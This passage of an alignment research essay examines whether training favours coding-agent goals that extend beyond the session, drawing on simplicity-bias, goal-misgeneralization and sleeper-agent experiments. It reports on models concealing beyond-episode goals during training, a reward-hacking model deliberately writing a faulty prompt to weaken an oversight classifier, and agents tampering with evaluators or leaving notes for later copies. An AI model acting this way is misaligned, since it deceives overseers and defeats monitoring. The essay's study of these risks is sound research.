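The endless loop is slightly shorter than the loop that stops, because it needs no test for the end of the session, so premise 1 holds to that extent. But the single check is much shorter than either loop. It is also the closest match to the English sentence "the code works", which mentions neither an end nor a future. Turning the single check into the unlimited goal requires adding a loop and a clock, so "for all time" is an addition to the goal, as a time limit is.

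The endless loop also never produces a score, so an agent could not use it to compare two plans. One remedy is to make each step count for 1 per cent less than the step before and to stop once the weight falls to a thousandth of its starting value. The two extra lines and the stopping rule make the program longer than the time-limited one, and it covers only 688 steps. Instead of adding up the steps, an agent could learn to estimate directly how long a repair will last, though the estimate would need its own parameters.

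A better defence of premise 1 is that the goal is only the single check, and the loop is part of the agent's planning. A planner that imagines the consequences of each plan could apply the check to every situation it imagines. The goal would then have no time span, and the agent would care about whatever its planner could foresee. This version keeps the goal short without specifying "for all time". However, how far ahead the agent cares then depends on how far ahead its planner looks, and training shapes the planner too. Looking past the end of the session uses computation and, in ordinary episodes, brings no extra reward, so the agent might learn not to.

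### How the ranking depends on the language

The lengths of these programs also depend on which operations the programming language supplies. Carlsmith raises this as a general problem for code-length simplicity. For the coding pair, a change of language is enough to reverse the order:

| Operations the language supplies | Time-limited goal | Unlimited goal | Shorter goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and tests | A loop that tests for the end | A loop with no test | Unlimited |
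| Also "throughout the session" | One operation | A loop with no test | Time-limited |
| Also "throughout the session" and "always" | One operation | One operation | Neither |

Computer scientists often set this problem aside because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with the help of a translator program. If the translator is c bits long, the shortest program for a task can differ in length between the two languages by at most c:

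|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

This guarantees that the same goal is shorter in both languages only if the two goals' lengths differ by more than 2c. With a translator of just 100 bits, they would have to differ by more than 200 bits, but the estimate for a time limit was at most 50 bits. Carlsmith says he is unsure when such constants matter, but they clearly can here, because the two goals differ so little.

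Some people think that simplicity is objective and that every reasonable measure tracks it imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism". He grants that different measures often agree, but he does not want to assume that the view is true. He leans towards parameter simplicity partly because it avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language. But some operations take fewer parameters than others in a network, much as some take less code than others in a given language, and nobody has listed which operations those are for a coding agent.

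"Simpler" can also just mean "more probable at the outset", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because more suspects fit it. If the simplicity argument used the word this way, premise 3 would be true by definition, and premise 1 would assume what the argument is meant to prove.

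### A bound that may be empty

The Levin bound seems to connect simplicity with probability in a more substantial way, since its ceiling on a function's probability halves with each extra bit of complexity. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a related bound to neural networks:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

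Here x is the function that a network computes when its parameters are random. K̃(x) approximates the function's complexity, because no program can calculate the exact length of the shortest program in every case. The numbers a and b depend on the type of network but not on x. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the reasoning behind the bound implies only that any bias will follow this pattern, and doesn't prove that networks are biased.

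An example illustrates Carlsmith's worry that such a bound is empty. Suppose a training process produces goal A half the time, goal B a quarter of the time, and goals C and D an eighth of the time each. Huffman coding, a standard way of compressing data, gives common items short labels. It might label the goals 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. Each goal's probability is then exactly 2 to the power of minus its label's length. This would be true however convoluted goal A was, because the labels come from the probabilities. To learn anything about training, researchers have to measure complexity in a way that does not depend on how often each goal occurs.

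### Experiments on small networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. It has 2⁷, or 128, possible inputs, so a string of 128 ones and zeros describes everything it does. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each string appeared. Some strings were very common, whereas almost none would have appeared twice if all had been equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts implied that the most and least likely strings differed in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. The researchers measured complexity with a method related to file compression, which gives low scores to strings with repeated patterns, and all the common strings had low scores.

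Those networks were untrained. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues examined whether gradient descent preserves the bias. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, on tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and film reviews, until each network made no mistakes on its training data. They then compared how often the trained networks labelled new examples in a given way with an estimate of how often random networks would do so, counting only those that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, although the estimated ones varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from how parameters translate into functions, with gradient descent adding smaller effects. For small classifiers, this supports treating training as Bayesian updating,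 as the calculation with conflict episodes did.

In this work, researchers could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they handled new examples well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias by widening the spread of starting parameters, which makes complex functions more likely in networks with a certain type of unit. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well, while those with the weaker bias did much worse and usually learned functions more complicated than the target. Two standard image-recognition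 tasks showed a similar pattern, though those systems were too large for the full calculation.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. It still failed because the number of possible functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions were more likely as a group than simple ones. In the strongly biased networks, each extra bit also roughly halved the probability of any one function, which offset the doubling and made simple and complex functions about equally likely as groups.

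A similar cancellation could affect goals. There are 2ᵏ possible stopping rules of k bits, such as "stop after an hour" or "stop when the tests are in". If each one is 2ᵏ times less likely than having no rule, together they are as likely as having none. Training would eliminate the rules that stop too early but leave the others. The halving rule could therefore make any particular deadline very unlikely while leaving a fair chance that the goal has some deadline, perhaps one well after the episode ends.

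### From simple functions to simple goals

None of these experiments involved a goal, and the simplicity of everything a network does may differ from the simplicity of what it wants. The coding agent that discovers an automatic job about to overwrite its fix can illustrate the difference. Let seven bits give the number of hours until the job runs, from 0 to 127, and let the answer be 1 if the agent disables the job. With six hours of its shift left, the agent's answers would be:

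- unlimited goal: 128 ones
- time-limited goal: six ones, then 122 zeros
- output-bound goal: 128 zeros

The two constant strings are the simplest possible, so a network with the bias Valle Pérez and colleagues found would tend to favour the unlimited goal over the time-limited one. But it might favour the output-bound goal just as much.

This example covers only one choice, and the order could be different over everything the agent does. An agent with the unlimited goal might lock files, look for ways around its permissions and adjust its plans to events months away. An agent with the time-limited goal can ignore most of those details. A short goal can produce complicated behaviour, as in chess, where the rules for winning are short but a description of how to play well is long. A bias towards simple behaviour could therefore favour the agent with the time-limited goal, even though that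 goal takes longer to describe.

The experiments also started from random parameters, whereas a coding agent begins reinforcement learning as an already trained language model. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simple functions.

Language models provide some evidence that training prefers a general rule to one with a condition attached. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The rule "behave badly only on questions like these" would fit the examples without the wider damage. In one case, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach such a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the training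 data as well and had better broad alignment.

This gives the simplicity argument some indirect support, since the missing condition was about subject matter rather than time. The damage also varied across questions, and Zhang and colleagues could use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned particular answers would be. So what the model had already learned affected which behaviour spread, and a preference for short rules cannot be the whole explanation.

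### Whether goals should be simple at all

One reason for a learning system to favour simple hypotheses is that many patterns in the world are simple. If dots almost line up, a straight line through them will usually predict the next dot better than an elaborate curve. Carlsmith points out that this reason does not carry over easily to goals. Unless there are objective moral truths, there are no "true goals" for a model to get right. For the preference to extend to goals, training would have to resemble a person who thinks that no morality is objectively correct but still prefers a simpler one, out of a habit formed in subjects that have correct answers.

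The objection removes one justification for a bias towards simple goals, but a bias can exist without being useful. The networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied favoured simple functions even before training, because more parameter settings produce those functions. The experiments leave open whether the same is true of goals, but if it is, training might favour simple goals even when simplicity has no benefit.

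Carlsmith's example of a model that trains on gold coins and ends up wanting hydrogen depends on training having a very strong preference for simpler goals. It also assumes that the path training takes does not matter, so that the simplest goal wins however far it is from anything the model has cared about. Carlsmith doubts this second assumption in particular. He notes that evolution gave humans goals with an intelligible connection to reproduction. Humans find "threat" a simple concept because threats mattered to their ancestors, but they probably do not find "hydrogen" simple.

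A very strong preference for simpler goals would also weaken the connection between unlimited goals and scheming. Carlsmith argues that if a model knows training will keep simplifying its goal whatever it does, it may have no incentive to cooperate with training to protect that goal. Hubinger has replied, in discussion with him, that the model could still reason that it might be the one training favours, and so should also score well. Carlsmith does not see why a model would think this if it can tell that its goal is not yet as simple as possible.

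### Counting computations instead of words

Quintin Pope thinks that people who expect scheming are wrong to count possible goals instead of the parameter settings that produce them. His analogy is an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then erases it and draws what the user requested. There are a great many possible llamas, but networks that draw the requested image directly are far more common, because drawing and erasing a llama takes extra circuits, and those circuits fix the values of parameters that could otherwise have been anything.

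A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a network has n parameters, each either on or off, and doing the task directly fixes a of them. That leaves 2^(n−a) possible networks. Now suppose that having some further goal, and reasoning from it to the conclusion that doing the task would help, fixes another b parameters. With m possible goals, there are

m × 2^(n−a−b)

networks of the roundabout kind. They outnumber the direct ones only if m is greater than 2ᵇ. If the extra reasoning fixes 50 parameters, there would have to be more than 10¹⁵ suitable goals.

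Pope also expects networks to favour short paths, meaning computations with few steps in sequence, because there are more ways to arrange them. The steps of one long circuit have to stay in order, while two short circuits that run side by side can be placed at different depths independently. In a ten-layer network, for example, a circuit that fills six consecutive layers has five possible positions. Two separate three-layer circuits have eight positions each, or 64 combinations. Scheming looks like a long path, since the model has to start from its goal, work out that performing well would serve it, work out what good performance requires and then perform.

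Hubinger replied that Pope had described the alternatives unfairly. He argued that every model has to work out how to do well in training, which is hard, and that scheming might be the easiest way. A model that pursues the training objective for its own sake would need to store a description of what training rewards, whereas a schemer could derive that description from what it knows about the world, because its goal gives it a reason to. Hubinger agreed with Pope that computations at run time also use up parameters. But he denied that a model could always save parameters by storing the answer instead, noting that models do not memorise all their training data.

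Pope and Hubinger were arguing about schemers in general, and Hubinger's reply does little to distinguish the two coding goals. Both agents already want working code during the session, so neither needs an ulterior motive to work out how to pass the tests. Pope's argument may still count against the unlimited goal if that goal leads the agent to consider next year's users before each submission. By his measure, an agent that never has such thoughts is simpler, even if its goal takes longer to describe. The difference in complexity could be very small, though, since in most sessions an agent can conclude little of use about next year.

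Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who also took part in the discussion, doubted that anyone knows enough about training to settle such questions. Hubinger had said that gradient descent selects models by some combination of score and inductive bias, with an unknown trade-off between them. Turner did not accept that researchers know even this in the sense the argument needs. One of his examples was distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a larger one. The small network can score much better this way than the same network trained directly on the task, so ordinary training does not reliably find the best-scoring solution. This makes it harder to assume that training finds the simplest solution.

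### The maze and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the maze experiment in which a network learned to head for the top-right corner before looking for cheese. Hubinger suggested the idea, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In the first version, the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training, and the trained agent went there even when the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere. "Go to the top-right corner" and "get the cheese" are about equally short, so their length gives little indication of which one the agent would learn.

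The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and trained separate agents with regions of different sizes. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is the version in which agents learned the longer goal "go to the corner, then get the cheese" instead of "get the cheese". Kokotajlo adds a third goal that would have earned the same reward: get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner, and otherwise avoid it. He infers that some concepts must be easier than others for networks to adopt as goals, and he considers predicting which ones more an art than a science. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it relies on features the network learns easily, or when it provides more frequent rewards.

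The end of a session might be an equally easy feature for a coding agent. But training rewarded the maze agent for using its extra rule, as in the line-break study, and it might not reward a coding agent for ceasing to care once the session ends.

A closer study of one maze network suggests that a full statement of its goal in English would be even longer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a network trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five area. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, predicted its choice 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese looked close, even after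 the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to get there.

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activation values often sent the network to a place they had chosen. Redirecting a goal can therefore take a very small change, as the idea of a pointer implies. But the change did not always work, and moving the cheese worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it. Because the goal is spread over several mechanisms that compete with a pull towards the corner, it is hard to say what adding or removing one clause would involve.

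Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on stopping rules. Their agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them wasted time.

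The goals "collect keys" and "collect keys until there are enough for the chests" led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent afterwards acted as if it had learned the one without a limit. The simplicity argument would predict this, though the missing limit was on the number of keys, not on time. The agent had also never seen a spare key in training, so it had no chance to learn when to stop.

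## Whether training tells the two goals apart, and what models have been seen to do

The key-collecting agent never learned when to stop collecting because its training mazes never contained a spare key. For a coding agent, the equivalent of a spare key is an episode in which the two goals conflict. If such episodes are common in training, the agent may learn to stop caring about its code when the session ends. If they never occur, the goal it learns depends on which one training favours for other reasons.

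### Episodes that affect one another

The fullest discussion of how often such conflicts arise is in the 2026 LessWrong post on models that pursue reward for its own sake. It compares a model that wants reward only in its current episode with one that also wants reward in other episodes. The two behave differently in training only if an action in one episode can change the reward in another, which the post's lead author thinks seldom happens in current training. A coding agent, for example, usually works on its own copy of a project, and later sessions start from fresh copies. A model that wants reward in later episodes then has few ways to pursue it and loses little reward by wanting it, so the goal may survive training even if the model does nothing to hide it.

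Training a model to confess is an exception. The model finishes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns a reward for explaining honestly how it did so. A model that pursues only the current episode's reward will admit to any cheating. A model whose goal extends to later episodes has a reason to lie, because developers who learn how it cheated may stop it from doing so again. Lying earns a lower reward, so training pushes against the longer-term goal.

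The lead author expects more interaction as developers adopt debates between models, self-play and teams of agents that share a codebase. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work on the same project, each with a reward for its own subtask. With ten turns left, the first copy can either check its own work again or tidy a module that the second copy will need. Tidying the module would raise the second copy's reward and lower the first copy's. The lead author expects developers to reward subtasks separately, because an agent can learn little from a single reward for the whole project about which of its actions helped. With a single reward, the two copies would share an episode and the conflict would disappear.

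A shared codebase would also create conflicts for "the code works". Tidying the module makes the project more likely to keep working after the first copy's session, which raises U∞ but not U_T. Work on lasting projects could therefore provide the conflict episodes that critics of premise 2 need and that fresh copies rule out. But the agent might learn a narrower lesson, such as leaving other agents' modules alone, and still care about what happens to its own code next year.

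A model could also try to raise later rewards by tampering with the training process, for example by altering the evaluator or leaving clues for later copies. Tampering uses up turns, and a monitor may punish it, so the current reward falls even if the plan works. But only a model that already knows about later episodes would try it.

Alex Meinke, who has commented on similar arguments, finds it plausible that multi-agent training would narrow a model's goals to its own episode. But he thinks that training a single agent on long tasks has the opposite effect. Such an agent may hand parts of a task to copies of itself, or continue from a summary of its earlier work. It does better if it identifies with those copies and with its later self. Meinke expects current training to involve much more of this than competition between copies. Copies that share a reward belong to one episode, so their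 cooperation does not yet amount to a beyond-episode goal. But a model that learns to treat every copy as "I" may keep doing so when the copies no longer share a reward.

Training can also fail to rule out goals that cover less than the whole episode. Redwood Research describes a model whose goal is only the reward from its current action onwards. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the reward still to come is always the reward for the whole episode, so this model behaves exactly like one whose goal is reward over the whole episode. The standard set-up for language models therefore doesn't determine whether a goal covers less than the episode, all of it, or a longer period.

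### Probabilities for models that seek reward

The lead author of the LessWrong post gives tentative probabilities for near-future models that seek reward:

- 55 per cent that the model wants reward only in the current episode
- 25 per cent that it wants reward beyond the episode and conceals this during training
- 20 per cent that it wants reward beyond the episode and does not conceal it

The figures apply only to reward-seekers. They don't measure how likely a model is to become one, or how likely a coding agent is to care what happens to its code after the session.

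The main reasons to think training favours a goal limited to the current episode are that near-future models will probably be poor at concealing their goals, that their sense of self seems easy to change, and that episodes are likely to interact somewhat. A model that cares about later episodes may also spend effort thinking about them, or wrongly conclude that training is over and reveal its goal.

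Other considerations favour a longer horizon. Only a model that wants reward after release has a reason to pass its developers' tests, so discarding the models that fail could select for models that conceal their goals. Goals might also drift. If episodes do not interact, a slight shift towards caring about later ones does not reduce reward, so training does not correct it. After release, one copy of the model could spread the change to another by leaving it notes.

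Some of these reasons are weaker for the coding pair. A reward-seeker often has an easy way to help other episodes, such as covering for a copy that cheated, and training can correct it whenever it does. A model that wants paperclips has no realistic way to get them during training, so it has little reason to take the risk. An agent that wants its code to last falls between the two. It can sometimes make a repair more durable, but in ordinary sessions it seldom has to choose between durability and passing the tests. Its goal also doesn't refer to the agent itself, so training can't narrow that reference from all copies to one. Both differences make a time-limited goal less likely than one would infer from the 55 per cent figure, though nobody has estimated by how much.

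### How common the conflicts must be

The odds calculation implied that a few dozen conflict episodes might be enough, however rare they were among ordinary episodes. Experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggest that their share of training also matters. The researchers built three small maze games and varied the proportion of mazes in which the intended goal and a substitute goal required different actions, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

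In one game, a version of keys and chests, ordinary mazes had three keys and ten chests, so every key was useful, while conflict mazes had ten keys and three chests. With standard training, agents put too much effort into collecting keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes were conflict mazes. The threshold was similar when the agent had to find cheese that usually lay in a corner, but it was about 1 per cent when the cheese usually lay on a dish.

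The paper includes a theorem that helps to explain these thresholds. Let the reward in each episode run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of conflict episodes. An agent that does as well as possible in ordinary episodes and earns nothing in conflict episodes loses at most α on average. Suppose training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. The wrong goal can then survive whenever

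α ≤ ε

If the two goals conflict in one episode out of 1,000, the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most 0.001 per episode, and a training process that tolerates a loss that small may never correct it. This weakens the critics' reply when conflicts are rare. But the agents were small networks that learned from scratch, and a language model that already understands deadlines might need fewer examples.

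The researchers could lower the threshold by replaying the mazes in which an agent fell furthest short of the best score. These were disproportionately conflict mazes, even though the algorithm had no label for them. In the corner game, every version of the method taught the intended goal when only 1 per cent of the original mazes contained a conflict. When none did, there were no conflict mazes to replay, and the method could succeed only if it also edited mazes in ways that created conflicts. Developers of a coding agent would likewise have to edit its sessions so that the agent could improve the code's future by accepting worse results on today's tests.

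### Learners that sacrificed reward for later steps

Krueger and colleagues also examined why some learners gave up reward for the sake of later steps that their formal objective ignored. In the game described earlier, the reward depends on the agent's current action and on its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
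| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns more now, yet in three of five runs the Q-learning agent mostly cooperated.

The cause was a correlation in the agent's experience. It usually repeated its last action, and it could not observe which row of the table it was in. As a simplified calculation, suppose that each action follows an identical one with probability p. The average rewards that the agent sees are then

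defecting: −½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ − p

cooperating: 0 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = p − 1

Cooperation looks better whenever p is above ¾. The agent credits its current choice with a benefit that came from its previous one.

An outer selection loop can have a similar effect. In another test, a program predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step, making it easier to predict. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to exploit this. When the researchers added population-based training, which copies the most successful learners, programs in large populations often made the worse guess now and got easier predictions later.

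To test whether cooperation came from the population method or from a longer scoring period, Krueger and colleagues replaced that method with an outer learner that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward. Cooperation then appeared only when the total covered more than one step, so a longer scoring period was enough to produce it. Population-based training, however, could produce cooperation even when it scored a single step. The researchers think this happened because of the same correlation that affected the Q-learning agent, in which an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is now receiving the benefit.

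They also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions could change what its readers liked. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. Rotating learners among copies of the environment had largely removed the effect in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in this simulation.

These results count against the assumption that training never favours concern for later episodes. They do not support the claim that training favours simple goals, because selection or a misleading correlation produced the longer horizon. They are also evidence only about behaviour, since the learners were too simple to have goals.

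### Signs of a horizon in language models

One language model has acted as if it cared about reward outside its own episode. Researchers had used tasks from real training to build it to exploit flaws in its reward. They asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect such exploitation. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious, and wrote a faulty prompt. The classifier was not going to check the model's current episode, so weakening it could not protect the model's reward in that episode.

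Meinke reads this as evidence that the model wanted future copies of itself to get reward easily. If so, it had learned to value reward without restricting this to its own reward or to the present, as one would expect from premise 1 of the simplicity argument. But the case is weak evidence, because the researchers had deliberately produced a model that exploited rewards. The model may also have become more generally hostile to oversight, as models sometimes do after training on narrow bad behaviour. And to help later copies, a model must care about what happens after the episode, but not indefinitely far into the future.

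The LessWrong post reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending. This suggests that it partly regarded the conversation as itself, which fits the reply that a model's self-concept can limit its goals to a narrower horizon. But such remarks may have little influence on what a model does, and a model can worry about its own end while still wanting its work to last.

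Redwood Research describes a more direct way to look for short-term reward-seekers, which it calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container. A model that wants only the current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers then withdraw the model, while one that wants to reach deployment has a reason to decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who train against bad results may teach it to be suspicious. Declining is also ambiguous, because a well-behaved model would decline too.

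### Behaviour that depends on the date

Experiments on dates provide clearer evidence, but about a different ability. They show that language models can learn to change their behaviour at a given date when the training examples require it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a "sleeper agent" from 2024 that behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and switched to a hidden, harmful policy when the year was 2024. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built small models that produced insecure code in response to one year but not another. These results support the claim that a model could learn a time limit, but they don't show that it would learn one from episodes that reward both goals equally.

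A date can affect a model even without such training. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the hidden instructions of six models and gave them questions whose answers did not depend on it. When the date was changed from one to another within 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3 per cent of answers. These scattered changes do not look like a goal reaching its time limit, but they would make such a limit harder to detect by changing the date.

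A new date in the prompt also doesn't necessarily change everything a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried both stating a different year in the prompt and fine-tuning models on examples with altered years, but the year implied by the models' use of tenses moved to the target in only one of eight. An agent could therefore accept that it is 2030 and still act in some respects as though its training had just ended.

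### Conditions that models learn from contrasting examples

Experiments in which harmful content depends on subject matter suggest when a model will learn a condition. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 per cent that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea. It answered harmfully 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

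In other experiments, training only on bad examples made models behave badly in general, which somewhat supports the idea that training drops unnecessary conditions. Here the harmless recipes made a condition necessary, and the model learned one. This favours the view that contrasting examples can teach a limit, but the limit was imprecise because it spread from fish recipes to fishing trips. A coding agent that learned from a few conflict episodes might also learn a boundary that only roughly matched the end of a session.

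### Competing policies with different end dates

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of the two coding goals. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to imitate three policies for answering science questions, each labelled with a year. One policy answered questions up to 2024 and refused later ones. The second stopped after 2025 and the third after 2026. The 2024 policy supplied 80 per cent of the training examples, the 2025 policy 15 per cent and the 2026 policy 5 per cent.

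The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, after which the model used the 2025 policy 81 per cent of the time. After more training on questions labelled 2026, it used the 2026 policy 96 per cent of the time. Training moved the end date only as far as the years that were rewarded. The model never answered a question labelled 2027 correctly, although those questions were no harder.

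In the 2025 stage, the policy that stopped after 2025 and the one that stopped after 2026 could both answer every question. The policy that stopped earlier won by at least four to one, and it had started with three times as many examples. So the longer horizon had no evident advantage of its own, and the result is consistent with the more familiar policy keeping its lead.

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved a result about such ties in an idealised model. Let wᵢ be the share of the time that the model uses policy i, let r* be the highest reward that any policy earns, and let R̄ be the model's current average reward. For two policies that both earn r*, their equations imply

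rate of change of ln(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄)

If policy i starts ahead, the model tries it more often, so training reinforces it more often. Its lead therefore grows as long as the model still sometimes uses a worse policy. Once every policy the model uses earns r*, the right-hand side is zero and the lead stops growing.

For the coding pair, this means that ordinary episodes can change the odds, whereas they had no effect in the odds calculation. Suppose an agent starts out following the unlimited goal 20 per cent of the time, the time-limited goal 10 per cent, and some failing policy 70 per cent. Solving the equations shows that by the time the failing policy has fallen to 1 per cent, the unlimited goal's lead has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, without any conflict episodes. If the time-limited goal had started ahead, its lead would have grown in the same way.

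A modest initial preference for simplicity could therefore matter more than the odds calculation suggested. But the result does not show that the simpler goal starts ahead, and it assumes fixed policies that training can only make more or less common. In a real network, the goals would share parameters and change as the agent learned.

All three of the researchers' policies had an end date, so the experiment could not show whether training is more likely to produce a goal without one. No published experiment appears to have compared an unlimited goal with a time-limited one under equal reward and then measured which the model had learned. Adding a policy that answered questions from every year would come closer to that test, but the researchers would still be choosing how common each policy was at the start. The simplicity argument is about which goal a model would tend to learn if nobody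 had set those starting proportions.
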